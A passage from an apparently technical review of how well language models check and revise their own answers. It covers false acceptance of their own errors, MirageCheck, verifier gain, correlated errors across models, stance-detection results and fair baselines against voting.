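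Revising makes more sense when the first answers are often wrong, or when the check supplies new information, such as a document that contradicts the draft. The recovery and harm rates are worth measuring on questions with known answers before turning revision on. This takes a large sample if the model is accurate, because a model with 95% accuracy gets only ten of 200 questions wrong, enough for only a rough estimate of the recovery rate.

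The third option is to abstain, which means giving no answer. This makes sense when the draft is doubtful and the revision is no better. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c, and no answer is worth 0. Answering is then better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above

c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. A tenant asking about a deposit might want that threshold, but someone looking for movie recommendations wouldn't.

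Abstaining and revising are hard to compare using a single accuracy figure. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that both can raise accuracy, but with different denominators. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If revision fixes five answers and breaks none, accuracy is 85%. If the model instead declines to answer 15 questions, ten of which it had wrong, it gets 75 of the remaining 85 right, which is 88% of the questions it answered but 75% of all the questions.

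*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes two simple ways to decide when to abstain. The model can abstain if it judges its own answer false, though this would be of little use for a model like Claude 3 Haiku that recognizes few of its errors. Or the model can answer the question again several times, each time with a conflicting answer in the prompt, and abstain if its answer changes in most cases. In the method from *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), the model receives the factual claims that passed earlier checks and replies to a multiple-choice question with either an option or "ABSTAIN".

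In a long answer, the model can also keep some claims and change others. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) includes a prompt with instructions to delete any claim the model isn't confident about or replace it with a vaguer one. For instance, "The landlord can keep £300" might become "The landlord can keep part of the deposit in some cases". This preserves some useful information, but only if the model's confidence is a good guide to which claims are wrong.

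MPVStance cannot abstain, because its last step must choose "favor", "against" or "neutral". "Neutral" is a poor substitute for abstaining because it generally describes the writer's attitude, not the model's uncertainty, although the neutral labels in SemEval-2016 are an exception. With "uncertain" as a fourth output, the system could withhold a label or pass the text to a person when the checks leave two labels about equally likely.

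## Why a model accepts its own errors

Whatever misled a model when it wrote a draft can mislead it again during the check. The Sydney example shows this for factual errors, but it applies to logical and contextual errors too. If the model takes "every nurse knows first aid" to mean that only nurses know it, the conclusion about Maria will look valid the second time too. And if it overlooked "if the heating worked" when it summarized the tenant's email, it may overlook the phrase again when it checks the summary against the email.

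### VeriMap: checking answers about medical images

The most detailed measurements come from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an audit called VeriMap on six small open vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each model answered questions from five collections, for example about which organ a scan shows or how many lesions are visible. Then, in a fresh prompt with the same image, it judged whether its answer was correct.

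On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, with individual models ranging from 46% to 92%. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and collection, the model was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

A checker that accepts nearly everything would also produce a high rate, so Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it who wrote them. They then adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had written it. (These are odds, not probabilities. If a checker accepts 60% of other models' errors, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them by 2.3 gives an acceptance rate of 78%, and multiplying them by 8.5 gives 93%.)

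Part of this is a general preference for familiar answers, because the models also favored their own right answers. But averaged over the six models, the preference was about 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers.

Blind checking, as in the stricter versions of Chain-of-Verification, didn't solve the problem. When the models answered the question again without seeing their wrong answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. In a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. Even on questions with two possible answers, where switching answers would have corrected the error, only 13.9% were right. Most of these errors therefore didn't come from copying the draft.

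Jin and colleagues also ran the check in a five-round loop that returned the checker's verdict and explanation to the model that wrote the answer. Depending on the collection, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

### Text and larger models

The false acceptance rate is probably lower than 71.0% in most other uses. In a smaller comparison of five models, it was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones. Medical questions often depend on a fine visual detail, and a model that missed the detail once may well miss it again.

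Models accept many of their own errors in text too. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a test in which a text model judged its own wrong answers and wrong answers from elsewhere. It accepted about 60% of its own, as calculated from the reported sensitivity and bias. Of the outside answers, it accepted 31% of those that were hard to tell from right answers, 11% of those that were easy to tell, and 2% of those unrelated to the question. This is consistent with the VeriMap result, although a model's own errors may also just be more plausible than errors researchers pick.

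Samanta and colleagues tested eight models on reasoning problems. The models caught 55% of their own wrong solutions when they could see the full solution. Having them answer checking questions without seeing it, as in Chain-of-Verification, raised this to 59% without increasing false alarms. They still accepted about four in ten wrong solutions, and larger models weren't consistently better at checking.

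None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may catch more of their own errors. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after being trained specifically to do so.

### MirageCheck: testing the difference between two answers

Jin and colleagues argue that the ordinary check fails because it amounts to solving the same problem again. The checker needs evidence that would be different if the answer were wrong.

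A small experiment supports this. Models judged claims about whether a region of a scan lay left or right of the middle, or above or below it. Some prompts also included one true coordinate. The models were correct in 48% of attempts with no coordinate, 57% with the coordinate needed to check the claim (such as the horizontal position for a left-or-right claim), and 44% with the other, irrelevant coordinate.

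MirageCheck, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, applies this idea to drafts that the ordinary check has accepted. It uses the same model throughout, in three stages:

1. Contrast: the model answers the question again without seeing the draft, which gives a rival answer. A call that can't see the image then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
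2. Measure: a fresh call gets the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and writes down what the image shows.
3. Bind: another call gets the written observation and both answers, in random order and with nothing to identify the draft. It picks the answer that the observation supports.

The draft stays approved only if the Bind step selects it. Suppose a draft counts two nodules in a scan and the rival answer counts three. The Contrast step could generate a request for the position of every visible nodule, Measure would list the positions, and Bind would match the list to one of the answers. The rival is used only to determine what to look for, never as a vote against the draft.

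It also matters that Bind shows both answers side by side. When Jin and colleagues asked one of the models, Phi-4, about two different answers in separate prompts, it accepted both in 187 of 255 cases. When the answers were direct opposites, such as "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

MirageCheck reduced false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best blind baseline, in which the model describes the relevant findings before it sees the draft. That figure comes from the per-model results, which average 59.4% for the baseline and 44.8% for MirageCheck. The per-collection results average 58.9% and 39.5%, a reduction of 19.4 points. Both sets should average the same 30 combinations of model and collection, so at least one probably contains a mistake. False acceptance fell in 29 of the 30 combinations and stayed the same in the other, so the direction of the effect is clear.

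The price is more false alarms. The table has the results for one of the five collections, PMC-VQA. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%:

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Random rejection of as many drafts as MirageCheck rejects | 66.3% | 23.1% | 55.3% |
| Reject if a blind second answer disagrees | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% |
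| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% |

MirageCheck is clearly better than rejecting drafts at random, but 64% is still a poor score for a checker. In the five-round loop, accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 41.3%, so MirageCheck prevented the damage caused by the ordinary check but didn't produce a real gain.

All three stages help reduce false acceptance. On a subset of another collection, the rate was 53% with the full method, 72% without Contrast, and 69% without either Measure or Bind. Letting the observer see the two answers during Measure raised it by only 3 points, so asking a question that separates the answers seems to help much more than hiding them.

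MirageCheck needs about nine calls per answer. On a subset of cases, it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote of nine ordinary checks accepted 76%. In describing Contrast, Jin and colleagues assume that the rival answer differs from the draft, but a blind second answer usually repeats the error. They don't explain what the method contrasts in that case.

### An illustration with a stance label

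Nobody has tested MirageCheck on stance detection, but it is easy to adapt. Suppose that a model labels the climate tweet "neutral" and then accepts its own label. There are only two other labels, so the software can supply both as rivals and doesn't have to hope that the model thinks of one. For "neutral" and "against", the three stages might go like this (all of the outputs are invented):

| Stage | What the call receives | Output |
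|---|---|---|
| Contrast | The target and the labels "neutral" and "against" | "How does the author rank this issue against others, and in which words?" |
| Measure | The tweet and that question | "Below the economy and healthcare, which the author calls 'more pressing issues'." |
| Bind | That observation, the two labels in random order, and the labeling rules | "Against" |

The system would then withdraw its approval of "neutral". It would also run the three stages for both "neutral" and "favor", making six calls in total. Contrast isn't given the tweet, so its question can't contain a verdict on the tweet, unlike the MPVStance question about neutrality.

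This could still fail if the call that reads the tweet misreads it just as the draft did, particularly if the author is sarcastic. The model may also read the tweet correctly but apply the wrong definition of "against". Bind therefore needs the labeling rules, because the same observation could support "neutral" under different rules.

### Verifier gain

Another remedy is to have a different model do the checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. These ranged from Sudoku and school math to commonsense and science questions. To compare checkers, they defined

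verifier gain = checker's precision − solver's accuracy.

The solver is the model that writes the answers. The checker's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are right. Suppose that a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and three imaginary checkers judge its answers:

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
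| Accepts everything | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0 points |
| Lenient | 57 | 28 | 67% | 7 points |
| Stricter | 54 | 12 | 82% | 22 points |

The gain estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept answering each problem until the checker accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 solver-checker pairs. The gain predicted the actual improvement well, and more accurately when the solver had up to ten attempts than when it had three.

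A checker's accuracy can be more misleading than its gain. When the solver is usually right, a checker that accepts every answer has high accuracy but zero gain.

The main comparison covered 21 models that had been through post-training, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when it checked other models from the same family (such as a large Llama model checking a small one), and largest when it checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems gained no more from checking themselves than weaker models did, and they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from their own family.

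One reason may be that strong models already check their work while writing it, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The more a solver model's written solutions resembled the checker's own, the more of its wrong answers the checker accepted, even when the two models came from different families.

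Part of the advantage of using a checker from another family may come from differences in model strength, however. A strong model that checks other families is often checking weaker models, and it can detect their mistakes because it wouldn't make them. It has no such advantage when it checks itself. If a designer's main model is already the best available, an outside checker will probably help less than these averages suggest.

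Gains also depended on the type of task, and were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and math problems than for questions that require recalling facts. This fits the earlier contrast between the fifth-degree equation and the capital of Australia. Stance detection wasn't among the nine benchmarks, but it is probably also hard to check, because checking a label requires much the same reading of the text as choosing it.

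### Errors that a model repeats every time

Some wrong answers come up only occasionally, and asking the model again often exposes them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors a model repeats when asked again, which they call self-consistent errors. They took each model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more with some randomness. They counted a self-consistent error when all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

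One study compared nine Qwen and Llama models with between one and 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample. Their self-consistent errors, which recur across samples, were about as common as in small models, or slightly more common. As models grow, asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers therefore reveals a smaller share of their errors.

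Every detection method they tried did worse on these errors. The table has AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, where 0.5 is chance:

| Detection method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Measure how much the meaning of its answers varies | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Train a classifier on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
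| Add a classifier on a second model's internal activity | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The simple self-check in the top row is only modestly better than guessing on self-consistent errors. Measuring variation is slightly worse than guessing, because these errors vary less than many right answers do. A second model helped, partly because different models seldom make the same error consistently. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

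### Errors that different models share

However, a second model may make the same errors as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

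This is consistent with the 9.6%, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can correctly answer most of the questions that the first gets wrong, and still tend to give the same answer as the first when it fails. Multiple-choice questions also make matches more likely, since many models can choose the same plausible wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

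Different models' errors agree partly for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces much of the apparent pattern in these errors to a preference for certain answer letters. Rotating the options and counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every rotation would remove most of that effect.

Errors that every model makes limit how accurate a panel of models can be. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition math problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A system that selects one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, therefore can't exceed 94.8% accuracy on the 330 problems. The real limit could be higher, because models may have answered some of the 17 correctly in a form the grading software didn't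 recognize.

Unanimous agreement on a wrong answer can be much rarer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on none of 530 math problems and on six of 198 graduate-level science questions. Four of those six were real shared errors. In one, the models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. For problems with checkable answers, a panel like this seems quite safe.

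The problem looks worse for judgements about text. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items that tested whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In about half of the wrong verdicts on those items, the judges reported a contradiction where most human annotators didn't. A shared tendency like this could affect stance detection, where a panel might agree that a mildly critical text is "against" its target.

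### Choosing a second checker

The correlated misses that weaken a vote among several checks also limit a pair of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For pairs from the same family, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36, and for pairs from different families 0.26. The table applies those values to invented error rates:

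| Second checker | p₁ | p₂ | ρ | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical errors | 20% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Same family | 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, but more accurate | 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

In this example, halving the second checker's error rate helps more than switching to another family. The measurements are similar. Across 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the models' judgements, different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. (Both figures come from classifiers that read the models' internal activity, not from their written verdicts.)

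*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with written verdicts. In the system it tests, some model calls propose quotations for or against a claim, and an auditor judges each quotation without knowing which side it is meant to support. With Qwen in every role, 79% of the definite verdicts were right. Replacing the auditor with a Gemma model of similar size gave 77%, and did not make the system's errors more independent of a single Qwen judge's errors. All of the models read the same evidence, so a misleading passage could have affected both Qwen and Gemma.

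These results conflict somewhat with those of Lu and colleagues, who found a clear benefit from using a checker from a different model family. The tasks and measures differ, since verifier gain also depends on how many right answers the checker accepts. A designer should probably choose the most accurate checker available and, if several are equally good, pick one from a different family than the model being checked.

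Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no correct answers. It gives each checker a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A checker that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and two checkers that both do this share an error. For stance detection, a designer could ask in one call whether "favor" is the correct label for a tweet and in another whether "against" is. The test misses any checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because that result looks the same as a correct answer. A high rate of contradictions is a good reason not to use a checker, though a low rate is only weak evidence that it is reliable.

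## Measuring the gain over a single-pass answer

The obvious way to test a checking procedure is to compare its final answers with its drafts. But MPVStance takes 36 calls per text, and a model with 36 calls to spend might do better than one draft even if the checks themselves were useless. A fair comparison needs five things:

- **The same model.** If a newer model with checks beats an older one without them, the newer model may deserve the credit.
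- **The same draft prompt.** Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that one reported gain from revision disappeared when the first prompt contained fuller instructions.
- **Equal computation.** The alternative should be able to spend as much, for instance by answering the question many times and taking a vote.
- **Unseen test data.** If the model saw the labels in training, its score partly measures memory.
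- **Recoveries and harms.** A small net gain can come from a few corrections or from a large number of changes that mostly cancel out.

### MPVStance against earlier systems

Zhang and colleagues compare MPVStance with 14 other results on SemEval-2016. The table has F1 for the best of those 14 on each target, for MPVStance with the Mistral model, and for the same system without the multi-criteria checks:

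| Target | Best earlier result | MPVStance | Without the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 80.3 | 80.6 | 78.2 |
| Hillary Clinton | 81.7 | 82.5 | 79.3 |
| Feminist movement | 70.2 | 86.7 | 82.3 |
| Legalization of abortion | 71.0 | 81.6 | 78.4 |
| Atheism | 70.8 | 81.5 | 79.2 |
| Climate change | 68.5 | 80.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 73.8 | 82.2 | 78.9 |

MPVStance leads by an average of 8.5 points, and 5.2 of those remain without the checks. So most of the lead comes from something other than the checks, such as the choice of model or the prompts. Even with the irrelevant questions about capital cities, the average was 75.8, above the earlier results. For the two politicians, however, the lead is under one point and disappears without the checks.

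On VAST, MPVStance scored 83.1 with Mistral, 80.8 with LLaMA and 80.2 with Qwen. The best earlier system, CKI, scored 80.7, which is higher than the Qwen result, although the results table marks Qwen's score as significantly better than the baselines. Removing the checks lowered the Mistral score by 1.6 points, removing the retrieval module lowered it by 1.5, and removing the comparison and revision steps lowered it by 1.2.

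What would help most is the score of the same three models on SemEval-2016 with a single prompt, but the paper doesn't include it. The nearest thing is a row for GPT-3.5, a different model, and its scores look too low. In *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) tested two early versions of ChatGPT with one short question per tweet:

| Target | GPT-3.5, as listed in the MPVStance paper | ChatGPT, January 2023 | ChatGPT, February 2023 | MPVStance with Mistral |
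|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 68.7 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 82.5 |
| Feminist movement | 44.7 | 80.8 | 72.0 | 86.7 |
| Legalization of abortion | 51.5 | 68.3 | 61.7 | 81.6 |

All of these scores average F1 for "favor" and "against", though the sets of tweets may differ. The scores for atheism are even further apart. GPT-3.5 gets 13.3 in the MPVStance paper when asked to reason step by step, while *MSME* (2025) reports 64.1 for step-by-step prompting, not necessarily with the same model. Single-pass scores on this collection evidently vary too much for a figure from another paper to replace a proper baseline.

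### The same model with and without checking

Zhang and colleagues do make the right comparison on five difficult subsets of VAST. Each cell has accuracy for a direct answer, then for the full procedure:

| Subset | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text never names the target | 68.5 → 75.8 | 69.3 → 77.6 | 70.1 → 77.7 |
| Several topics in one text | 65.2 → 74.3 | 66.1 → 76.0 | 67.3 → 76.2 |
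| Several stances in one text | 63.3 → 73.1 | 64.2 → 75.5 | 65.7 → 78.3 |
| Quotations | 70.5 → 78.5 | 71.8 → 80.4 | 72.2 → 80.6 |
| Sarcasm | 65.1 → 73.9 | 66.4 → 76.8 | 68.0 → 78.2 |

Mistral gains 7.6 to 12.6 points, and the other two models gain similar amounts. This is the best evidence for MPVStance. The gains are large and appear in all 15 comparisons, so the procedure as a whole very probably does better than a direct answer on hard texts.

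These results may not carry over to the full test set. Direct answers were wrong on about a third of these texts, which left many errors to correct and relatively few right answers to harm. On the whole of VAST, the losses from removing the three components one at a time add up to only 4.3 points. This could be because the total gain is smaller on easier texts, or because the components overlap, so that when one is missing the others still correct many of the same labels. The procedure already writes a draft for each of the 3,006 test texts, so scoring those drafts would measure the total gain with almost no extra work.

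In this comparison, the direct answer also uses one model call, while the full procedure uses about 36. A vote among 36 direct answers might have closed some of the gap.

All of these figures are about labels. To measure hallucination, someone would have to read the explanations the model gave before and after checking and count the claims that the text doesn't support. The paper gives one such example, the climate tweet, but no count.

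### How much could be chance

Zhang and colleagues averaged five runs with the temperature set to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the five runs should be nearly identical. Averaging them shows that the software is stable, but not how much the scores would change with different texts or slightly different prompts.

The uncertainty from the choice of texts depends on how many labels changed. If one version of a system corrects r of another version's labels and spoils h of them, out of n texts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

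√(r + h − (r − h)²/n) / n.

A difference of about two standard errors or more is unlikely to be due to chance. For example, MPVStance's comparison and revision steps added 1.2 points on VAST, a net gain of roughly 36 correct labels. If they corrected 36 labels and introduced no errors, the standard error is 0.2 points and the effect is clearly real. If they corrected 236 labels and introduced 200 errors, the standard error is 0.7 points and the effect could be due to chance.

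The climate change score is the least certain of the six. Only 26 of the 564 tweets on this target are "against", yet F1 for "against" makes up half of the score. Suppose the model finds 20 of the 26 and wrongly labels six other tweets "against". Finding one more would raise the score by 1.2 points. Removing retrieval lowered the score by 1.6 points, so one or two tweets might account for the drop.

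A score of 80.4 is also hard to reach with so few "against" texts. If F1 for "favor" is 90, F1 for "against" must be about 71. A model that finds 21 of the 26 "against" texts could then mislabel only about 12 of the other 538 texts as "against". That would be impressive for a model with seven billion parameters, especially when many of these texts are as debatable as the tweet about more pressing issues.

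### Test data that the model may have seen

SemEval-2016 has been public for a decade, so its tweets and labels may be in the training data of any recent model. Aiyappa and colleagues raised this concern about ChatGPT, because another group had tested it on these tweets soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and OpenAI used some of what users typed to update the model. When Aiyappa and colleagues repeated the test on the January 2023 version, F1 for three targets had risen by an average of almost 9 points, but most of that gain was gone in the February version.

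The researchers say the model might simply have improved, and that they can neither prove a leak nor rule one out. The earlier testers are known to have entered the tweets, but it isn't known whether they also entered the labels.

*CoreEval* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaked the SemEval-2016 stance test to eight open models. Training on the labeled test set as well as the normal training set raised F1 by 5 to 12 points, while leaking the texts without their labels changed it by less than half a point. The paper also rewrote the test with recent news, and the stance detection scores of 11 models fell substantially. Leaked labels are one possible reason, but the new texts may also have been harder to interpret.

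A leak that raises scores by 5 to 12 points could account for much of MPVStance's lead over older systems. It matters less in a comparison of the same model with and without checking, because it raises both scores. It might even hide some of the gain from checking, since a model that has memorized the right labels makes fewer errors to correct.

*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that methods for detecting from a model's behavior whether test questions leaked into its training data can be weak, and that detection is hardest with closed models. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a web search flagged 13.8% of the questions in an exam benchmark as exposed, while tests of the models' behavior flagged 72.5%. Rewording the questions helps if a model has memorized them word for word, but other kinds of memorization require new test material.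 For stance detection, the simplest solution is to label posts written after the model's training data ends.

### Refining an answer or sampling more of them

The strongest low-compute alternative to checking is to ask the model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared the two methods using the same number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, with 150 math problems in each test.

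One of the methods was Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its answer, here for three rounds. It wrote about five to six times as many tokens as a single answer. The table has accuracy in percent:

| Model and test | Single answer | Self-Refine | Vote with the same number of written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, school math | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, competition math | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
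| 3B, school math | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, competition math | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, school math | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, competition math | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In five of the six rows, three rounds of criticism did not change accuracy at all. Either the models hardly ever changed their answers, or their recoveries and harms canceled out, which is another reason to report both.

Mirzaei made 36 comparisons of seven methods against voting, using the same amount of compute. None of the methods was significantly better than voting, and ten of the comparisons were significantly worse. All ten involved methods that required the model to inspect its own output. Only two of the ten remain significant under a stricter correction for the number of comparisons.

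Mirzaei isolated the checking step by having each model write eight answers and choose the best, then comparing its choice with the most common answer among the same eight. The most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher for the two smaller models. For the 7B model, the gap was 1 to 2 points and could be due to chance. The gap was smaller mostly because the 7B model chose the majority answer more often. When it chose a different answer and one of the two was right, the majority answer was right at least two-thirds of the time.

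A method can also appear effective because it leaves every answer unchanged. Reflexion, which revises an answer only when the model labels it wrong, did fairly well with the smallest model. Mirzaei found that this model had labelled all its answers correct and so never revised any. A test should therefore record how often the check flags an error.

*Refining Over Resampling* seems to contradict these results. Its method generates eight answers, puts each through four rounds of criticism and correction, and then takes a vote. This beat a plain vote among eight answers by an average of 4 to 12 points, depending on the model. But each round takes three calls per answer, so the refined version used 104 calls and the plain vote used eight. The paper acknowledges that it didn't give the plain vote the same amount of computation.

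The biggest gain in that paper may also reflect a weak baseline. Refinement raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on competition math from 29.4% to 58.0%. In Mirzaei's experiments, an instruction-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on a sample of the same problems just by voting among eight answers. The two papers may have used different versions of the model, but a better first prompt or a better version might have raised the score as much as refinement did.

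Reading also uses tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compares voting with debate, in which several copies of a model read and respond to one another's answers. With the same token budget, voting did at least as well in 93% of 980 comparisons, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. Self-refinement did worse than debate as the number of rounds grew, because the model has to reread its draft every round and there is no vote to make up for the tokens this uses.

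The size of the budget can change how methods rank. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), which tests models that reason at length, rereading a full first attempt left almost no room in the normal budget to write a second. Doubling the budget helped Reflexion more than it helped the paper's own method, because Reflexion rewrites the whole answer and is the most likely to run out of space. Methods are therefore worth comparing at two or more budgets.

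None of this shows that voting would beat MPVStance, since Mirzaei tested only small models, and only on math. Voting helps when errors vary from one attempt to the next, but a model that misreads a sarcastic tweet may misread it every time. Stance labels are easy to count, so the two methods could still be compared. Voting doesn't work for a summary of the tenant's email, because no two summaries will be identical. Mirzaei points out that self-criticism may well be more useful for open-ended writing like this, where voting, the strongest alternative, isn't available.

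### Where a second pass helps

The kind of task makes a large difference. Stav and colleagues had five models answer, look at their answers again and revise them. One task was to find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)". Finding the values can take a long search, but checking them only takes substitution, as with the fifth-degree equation. The table compares this task with the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems. The last two columns are calculated from the reported shares:

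| Model and task | First answer | Revised | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, formulas | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 73% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, BBEH | 42.0% | 47.8% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |

On the formulas, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, presumably because substitution confirmed that the original answer was right. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so with more than a third of its right answers.

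Stav and colleagues also had two strong models rate each type of BBEH problem for how much reasoning it takes and how easily its answers can be checked. Both ratings correlated with the gain from revision (0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of checking). Types rated low on both, such as recommending a movie, usually showed no gain or a small loss.

A stance label is more like a movie recommendation than a logical formula, so a generic request to reconsider would probably improve stance detection only slightly. MPVStance's gains on the hard subsets are much larger than this pattern suggests, perhaps because its specific questions tell the model what to look for. Comparing MPVStance with a vote among the same number of direct answers would help test that explanation.

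The study doesn't include such a vote either, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation. When answers are this easy to check, a program could instantly test each set of values the model proposes and request another until one works.

Checking can also change an answer in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) applied Chain-of-Verification to programming problems and short stories. The method had little effect on how often programs were correct and met their constraints. But for most models it made the output more varied, and stories from two Llama models scored about 5% to 8% higher on a measure of diverse wording. More varied wording might be welcome in a story, but less so in a legal summary that should use the same terms throughout.

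### The baseline has moved

Most of the methods in this field were developed when a single-pass answer meant a direct answer or a short explanation. Reasoning models, sometimes called thinking models, write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) lists OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. These chains often include checks, such as the "let me check" remarks that Lu and colleagues counted.

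*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) has results for the same models with this reasoning switched on and off. For one small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, they were:

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 72.7% | 85.7% | 261 | 2,455 |
| Competition math | 68.6% | 83.8% | 1,411 | 5,445 |
| Graduate-level science | 18.2% | 24.8% | 945 | 9,818 |

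The gains in math, 13 and 15 points, are larger than MPVStance's gains on the hard VAST subsets, and they come from one call with no separate checking stage. The model does more than check its answer in that reasoning, so these gains don't measure the value of checking alone. They do raise the score that a separate check has to beat.

The little evidence on strong recent models suggests that they gain less from checking their own answers. In the experiments by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro improved only from 84.0% to 85.1% on the multiple-choice BBEH problems and from 80.9% to 82.3% on the others.

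The three models in the MPVStance experiments were not reasoning models. A team using the procedure in late 2026 would probably start with a much stronger model, so the published gains are a poor guide to the gains it would see. The useful test would compare the procedure's answers with the same model's normal answers, produced with reasoning, and with its answers when given a larger reasoning budget.

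### Cost and delay

"Equal cost" can mean several things, and the choice matters for a procedure that reads much more than it writes. The token counts below are invented but plausible for MPVStance on one tweet:

| Step | Calls | Tokens read per call | Tokens written per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1 | 150 | 100 |
| Question | 11 | 250 | 30 |
| Answer, with documents | 11 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Compare | 11 | 250 | 80 |
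| Revise | 1 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Final label | 1 | 1,500 | 50 |
| Total | 36 | 19,250 | 2,340 |

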